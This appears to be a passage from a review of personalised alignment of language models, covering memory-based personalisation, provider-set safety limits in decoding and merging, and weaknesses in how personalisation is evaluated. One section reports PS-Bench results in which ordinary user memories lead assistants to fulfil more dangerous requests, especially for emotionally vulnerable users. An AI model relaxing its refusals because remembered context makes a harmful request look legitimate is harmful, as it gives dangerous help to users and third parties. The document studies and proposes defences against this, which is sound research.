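Models varied widely in how well they avoided irrelevant details. With both profile and memories, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. An instruction to consider whether the personal context was necessary before answering raised Claude Haiku's score to 91.0. But its recall of useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, compared with 83.0 when it had no context. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant facts seems to stop it from mentioning them, but they continue to influence its advice.

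Users may welcome some of the changes that PRISK counts as risks. Someone who is upset may want an assistant to adapt its tone, even when answering a factual question. But for the law firm, advice that drifts towards the partners' own view of a case would be a serious defect.

### When harmless memories weaken refusals

Memories can also affect safety. PS-Bench, the benchmark in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, compares assistants with and without memories on the same dangerous requests. The memories are untampered and come from ordinary conversations about routines, hobbies, work and plans. The tests covered ten simulated users, five language models and five memory systems, each adding three memories to a request.

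The table shows the percentage of dangerous requests that the assistant fulfilled. Mem0 is a system that stores relatively abstract memories.

| Model | No memory | With Mem0 | Range over all five systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 27.1 | 24.5–29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 | 26.8–29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 | 19.9–24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 | 14.0–22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 21.4–30.9 |

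Every combination of model and memory system became less safe. The increases of 15.8% to 243.7% reported in the paper are relative. The smallest corresponds to a rise of 3.7 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, and the largest to a rise of 21.9 points for DeepSeek.

Mem0 caused the smallest increase for four of the five models, though not for GPT-4o. Systems that store detailed episodes mostly did more harm. This suggests that a provider can reduce the risk by storing "enjoys hiking" instead of a full account of a camping trip. But the systems also differ in other ways, so the level of detail may not explain the whole difference.

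The proposed explanation is that personal context makes a dangerous request look innocent. In one example, a user's history of hiking led the assistant to treat a harmful request as a question about campfires. The PS-Bench researchers tested this by adding harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness. With GPT-4o, unsafe answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. Retrieving memories by similarity is therefore a particular problem, because it selects those most likely to make a request seem legitimate.

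In Qwen3-8B, adding memories also moved the internal representation of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. This is consistent with the explanation, but the shift might not be what causes the unsafe answers.

The effect also depended on the user. When the researchers reworded dangerous requests to suit each person's history, the increase was largest for a simulated user who had lost several people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for one who mostly discussed daily routines. An average over users can therefore hide a greater risk for vulnerable people.

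As a remedy, the assistant checks whether any retrieved memory could make the request seem acceptable, and if so adds a reminder not to use personal information as a justification. For GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the share of unsafe answers from 28.7% to 19.6% with one memory system and from 29.7% to 24.1% with another. The first system also answered questions about past conversations slightly better, but the second system's score on them fell by nearly a fifth. The reminder may therefore also discourage legitimate uses of memory.

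### Limits that a client can't change

Kirk and co-authors argued in 2023 for keeping personalisation within bounds, and Jang and colleagues describe that proposal as a taxonomy and policy framework for aligning models with personalised feedback. Guan and colleagues also put universal values first. They would use ethical principles to set the weights of those values, and use the client's feedback only to set the trade-offs between personal preferences.

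To put this into practice, a provider must decide which facts about a client can change a limit. For example, a rule against discussing lethal doses would be too broad for a hospital. But the PS-Bench results show that it is dangerous to let a model infer permission from what it remembers. The provider could instead confirm that the customer is a hospital and record this in settings that only the provider can edit. The assistant would then use its memories to tailor its answers, but not to decide which requests to accept.

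Separating the steps, as Pref-Aligner does, could enforce such a rule in prompts. If the assistant decides whether to answer before it sees any memories, the memories can't influence that decision. Okite and colleagues tested the method only on factual questions, so it is unknown how well it would protect refusals. The editing step would still need its own safety check.

For guided decoding, the provider can add a cost $c$ for harmful content, with a weight $\lambda$ that the client doesn't control:

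$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + w\,r_{\text{client}} - \lambda\, c$$

In the earlier example, the client's reward favoured an unsafe opening by 3. With $w = 3$, a penalty of 10 would reduce the probability of that opening from 89% to less than 0.1%. If the client could raise $w$ to 5, the probability would rise to about 13%, so the provider also has to limit $w$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes using a safety constraint to set the balance between reward and cost, instead of tuning it by hand.

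Merging is harder to limit. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, a mixture of shared rewards preserves any ranking that all the rewards agree on, but a mixture of models is not guaranteed to do so. Merging two models that both refuse a dangerous request could, in principle, produce a model that answers it. Negative weights add another risk because they let a client move away from a model trained for harmlessness. Shen and colleagues found that answers from a method that allowed negative weights were usually preferred to those from their own method, so clients may well ask for negative weights. A provider that lets clients choose the weights freely would need to test the merged models themselves, including mixtures near the edges of the permitted range.

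## What the tests measure and what they miss

Many of the gains researchers report for personalised models are in ranking pairs of finished responses. But clients read what a model writes, and a model that ranks two responses correctly may still write a poor one.

### From ranking to writing

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, checked whether better ranking leads to better writing. They trained small reward models with several methods, including LoRe, PReF and VPL, as well as ordinary reward models that ignore who is asking. They then used these to guide the decoding of assistants with up to 7 billion parameters, and measured three things:

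- Ranking accuracy is how often the reward model scores the client's preferred response higher.
- Policy accuracy is how often the full decoding score, which adds the assistant's own log-probabilities to the reward, favours that response.
- Overlap is how closely the text that the guided assistant writes matches what the client wrote.

To measure overlap, Rezk and colleagues needed clients who had written something themselves, so they built a dataset called Pref-LaMP from researchers' papers. The assistant reads an abstract and writes a title, and a score called ROUGE-1 measures how many words it shares with the author's real title. In each preference pair, the rejected response is the title of a similar paper by someone else. The reward models learned from 485 authors and then adapted to 126 new ones, who had about 49 pairs each. These are some of the results with the 7-billion-parameter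 assistant:

| Method | Ranking accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) | Overlap (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 46.0 |
| Ordinary reward model | 85.0 | 69.1 | 46.0 |
| Ordinary reward model, averaging over tokens | 84.7 | 78.4 | 38.9 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 67.8 | 37.6 |
| No guidance | – | – | 45.5 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

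A gap of nearly 20 points in ranking accuracy made no difference to the text, and the method with the highest policy accuracy in the table produced some of the worst titles. Rezk and colleagues summarise such comparisons with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the methods in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The τ between ranking accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08–0.31 on Reddit summaries and 0.17–0.29 on PRISM. On Pref-LaMP, overlap had a slightly negative τ with both kinds of accuracy at every model size.

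For the larger assistants, putting a few retrieved examples in the prompt worked better than any guided method. It led by 2.9 points at 7 billion parameters and by 1.7 at 3 billion, somewhat less than the 3–5 points given in the paper's abstract. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the best guided methods led by about 1.5 points.

In Pref-LaMP, the rejected title belongs to a different paper, so anyone could often pick the right one by reading the abstract. That probably explains why a reward model with no information about the author reached 85%, and it means much of the 20-point gap comes from matching titles to abstracts rather than from personal taste. ROUGE-1 also penalises a good title that uses different words from the original, and examples in the prompt may raise the score simply by showing what a title usually looks like. LoRe and the ordinary reward model may have scored the same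 because the guidance was too weak to change many words.

The comparison also covered only about eight methods. With so few, τ would fall outside ±0.3 nearly a third of the time even if the two measures were unrelated, so the data can't rule out a moderate link. On Reddit summaries, LoRe's ranking ability did carry over to decoding, with a policy accuracy of 81% compared with 62–65% for the unguided assistants. Rezk and colleagues' results are good evidence against assuming that better ranking produces better text, but they don't show that it never does.

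### Why a good ranker can be a poor guide

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the scale of a reward model's scores. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the rankings unchanged, but in guided decoding it has the same effect as making the client's weight $w$ ten times larger, which may override the assistant's own judgement. Ranking accuracy also doesn't test how well a reward model scores unfinished answers, and one badly scored word can make the rest of the answer go wrong.

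Having the assistant write answers also exposes rare mistakes in the reward model. Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are bad in a certain way, and the reward model wrongly gives those answers its highest score. In a test on random pairs of the assistant's answers, about 2% of pairs contain a bad answer, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. But if the assistant writes 16 answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, it will pick a bad answer 15% of the time. With 100 answers, it will do so 63% of the time. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports a real case in which one version of a personalised reward model gave worse results the more candidates it had to choose from.

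A more recent benchmark gives similar figures, though its developers interpret them differently. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the text they produced with a 0.5-billion-parameter assistant. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it trained the assistant. Ma and colleagues call this link strong, and it is stronger than the 0.03–0.14 they found for two older benchmarks. With six models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

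### Clients who never change their minds

Most studies of personalisation don't involve the people the model is meant for. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 personalisation papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 18 used synthetic users, 17 used language models as judges, and only two ran studies with real end users.

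Simulated clients usually have perfectly consistent tastes, which makes differences between methods look larger. Suppose a real client picks the response it generally favours 80% of the time. A model that correctly predicts the client's leaning on 90% of pairs would have a measured accuracy of

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

and a model that predicts it on 80% of pairs would reach 0.68. An advantage of 10 points with a perfectly consistent client therefore shrinks to 6. In practice it would probably shrink further, because a model also learns less from inconsistent labels.

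Groups that researchers design to disagree also exaggerate the benefit of personalisation. If two equally large groups disagree on every pair, personalisation can add up to 50 percentage points to a shared model's accuracy. If they agree on 80% of pairs, a shared model can already get 90% right, so personalisation can add at most 10 points. Poddar and colleagues' language tests used two equally large groups that disagreed on every pair, whereas the Reddit annotators in Dong and colleagues' data each agreed with the majority on more than 80% of pairs.

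A dataset's name may not show that other models supplied the preferences. PReF's gain on PRISM, for example, was measured on preferences simulated by GPT-4o-mini, not on the choices of PRISM's participants. PReF's developers acknowledge this. They simulated the preferences because PReF needs many people to judge the same pair of responses, which the participants rarely did. Rezk and colleagues found that the resulting data contain exactly 50 simulated users for each of 1,809 pairs, a level of completeness that real preference data never have.

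### Models as judges

In some tests, model judges agree very well with people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge model chose the same response as the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. But the annotators were nine computer science students, who read someone else's profile and decided which response suited that person. The result shows that the model and the students matched responses to profiles in much the same way, but not which responses the people in the profiles would have chosen.

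Balepur and colleagues built a tool that infers a profile from a researcher's papers and writes literature reports to suit it. In tests with synthetic users and model judges, the tool did better than other systems on most measures. The team then interviewed 21 researchers for 90 minutes each. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, suggestions and reports, but they also pointed out nine kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated their expertise. Judge models never predicted the researchers' ratings better than always guessing the most common answer would have.

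A judge may also give the same response different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had each judge rate the same response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from that judge's most frequent score. The paper tested scores for single responses, so the result may not apply when judges compare two responses.

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no real opinion, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a judge's agreement with such answers is meaningless. It also notes that model judges can be biased by the length of an answer and by the order in which they read the two answers being compared. A judge that favours long answers would underrate a version of the model that had correctly learned the hospital's preference for short ones.

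Using a reward model to judge text it guided is even worse. In Rezk and colleagues' tests on Pref-LaMP with the largest assistant, a reward model called GenARM scored the text it had guided higher than the unguided text in 99.8% of cases, even though the guided text overlapped slightly less with the authors' real titles.

### What data from real people offer

PRISM is one of the most varied sources of real preferences. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with language models. The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations, including two about their values and two about something controversial, and to rate the responses from 1 to 100. Participants rated the responses differently even when the prompts were nearly identical, such as those asking whether God exists.

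PRISM is less useful for studying one client closely. Each person took part for about 70 minutes and didn't return later to judge the same responses again, so the study can't separate lasting preferences from passing ones. Participants mostly chose their own prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether their judgments differed because of taste or subject. The models' instructions also limited answers to 50 words, so PRISM provides little evidence about whether a client prefers one page or three.

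Each client also provides few comparisons. In Rezk and colleagues' version of PRISM, new clients had an average of 14.5 pairs each. If testers hold out seven of a client's pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Averaging over many clients reduces this error, but testers still can't tell which individual clients a method helped.

Even averages on PRISM depend on how the test is run. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe beat a shared reward model by ten points for new clients. Rezk and colleagues found the opposite on their full test set, where LoRe scored 56.5% and the shared model scored 64.5%. No personalised method beat the shared model, although PReF came within two points. Rezk and colleagues trained their own small model, so they weren't repeating Bose and colleagues' experiment. But they report that LoRe's published code didn't reproduce its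 advantage, which makes the PRISM result much weaker evidence for LoRe than it first appears.

*FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024) includes data from real users for federated training. The researchers took comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two models and pick the better answer. They kept users with at least five comparisons, which left 747 clients with a total of 9,508 pairs, or about 13 each. Most clients preferred longer answers, but to varying degrees.

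They then trained Alpaca-7B, an open model, with DPO. On two tests of instruction following, the average score out of 10 was 5.14 for the original model, 5.37 for models that clients trained alone, and 5.75 for the model trained with FedAvg. FedAvg also raised the model's safety score from 9.4 to 16.2, but slightly lowered its MMLU score, from 40.4 to 39.7. The figures for training alone come from only two randomly chosen clients.

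None of these scores measures how well a model suits the client who supplied the data. All seven federated methods in the comparison produce one shared model, and the preference test has no questions from the clients themselves. *Vision Paper* (2026) criticises alignment benchmarks in general for measuring only aggregate quality. It proposes a benchmark that would divide preference data by language, subject or demographic group and report results for the worst-served group, but this is still only a plan.

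Personalized RewardBench has questions from 2,830 users, but only one from each. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote two answers to every question, one that covered what the user wanted and one that deliberately avoided it. The highest accuracy in any subject area was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash. But in the main test Ma and colleagues gave the models no information about the user, so this figure measures how far a user's wishes match what people generally want. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. Having another model first infer from those questions what the user wanted restored accuracy, often to above its original level.

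### Four scores for two invented clients

A full test of a personalised model needs at least four scores, one for each kind of generalisation, with cross-client generalisation split into existing and new clients. The table below uses invented figures for the hospital and the law firm, which both start from the same shared model. All are percentages:

| Version | Own client | Other client | New client | General ability: reasoning / safety |
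|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, before | 70 | 75 | 68 | 80 / 97 |
| Hospital, after | 82 | 71 | 74 | 79 / 88 |
| Law firm, before | 72 | 76 | 70 | 80 / 97 |
| Law firm, after | 64 | 73 | 66 | 80 / 96 |

The first three columns give accuracy on new preference pairs. The second uses only the other client's pairs on which both clients would agree. In the third, a new clinic borrows the hospital's version and a new law firm borrows the existing firm's. Safety is the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses.

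Suppose the hospital supplies 90% of the test pairs. The average own-client score then rises from 70.2% to 80.2%, even though the law firm's score falls by 8 points and the firm would have been better off with the shared model. The average still rises, from 71% to 73%, if the two clients are weighted equally. The hospital's version also answers 12% of dangerous requests, up from 3%, which own-client scores don't measure.

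Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect in real ratings. They simulated letting different groups of 100 people choose one language model for everybody. When all 100 were white, their choice seemed to be better for the population as a whole than a representative group's choice, but non-white people were worse off.

To catch such losses, a tester has to report both the average and how many clients got worse, which takes a lot of data per client. The law firm would need about 275 test pairs for a fall from 72% to 64% to equal two standard errors, or fewer if both versions make mostly the same mistakes. Clients in PRISM and FedLLM-Bench typically have about 10 to 20 pairs in total.

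### Which scores the methods report

The next table shows which of the four scores the main experiments reported for some typical methods. A score for new clients counts only if those clients took no part in the shared training.

| Family | Example | Own client | Other client | New client | General ability | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | BAPO | Yes | – | – | Yes | 2–3.8 billion |
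| Penalties | Collins and colleagues' soft prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 8 billion |
| Shared and private parts | FedPDPO | Yes | – | – | – | 82 million–1.1 billion |
| Shared and private parts | FedALT | Yes | – | – | – | 7 billion |
| Shared starting point | FedGD | Yes | – | – | – | 0.5–2 billion |
| Client vectors | FedVPA-GP | Yes | – | Yes | – | 0.5–2 billion |
| Merging | Personalized Soups | Yes | – | – | Helpfulness only | 7 billion |
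| Preferences in the prompt | PERG | Yes | – | – | Yes | Up to at least 70 billion |

None of the studies fills all four columns. Collins and colleagues filled the first three, but used tasks with correct answers instead of preference pairs. Dong and colleagues' benchmark of existing methods covers everything except other clients, but it tested reward models, not the answers a language model would write with them. The harmlessness scores in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* don't count as general ability here, because half the clients preferred harmlessness.

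Some studies report figures that don't fit any of the columns. Jiang and Sarkar report gradient size, training loss and accuracy on training pairs. FedBiscuit produces a single language model shared by all clients, so its results can't be used to measure how well a model adapts to one client. For FedGD, Kim and colleagues add two measures of how easily a few training steps can improve a reward model, but neither involves generating text.

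The methods in the table that train or merge models used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Some tests of prompts and memories used larger and more recent models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only on ranking pairs of answers. Those tests don't show how training a current large model for one client would affect its other abilities.

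Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. In Rezk and colleagues' experiment, a provider that had tested only the smaller assistants would have chosen guided decoding, which was the wrong method for the larger ones.
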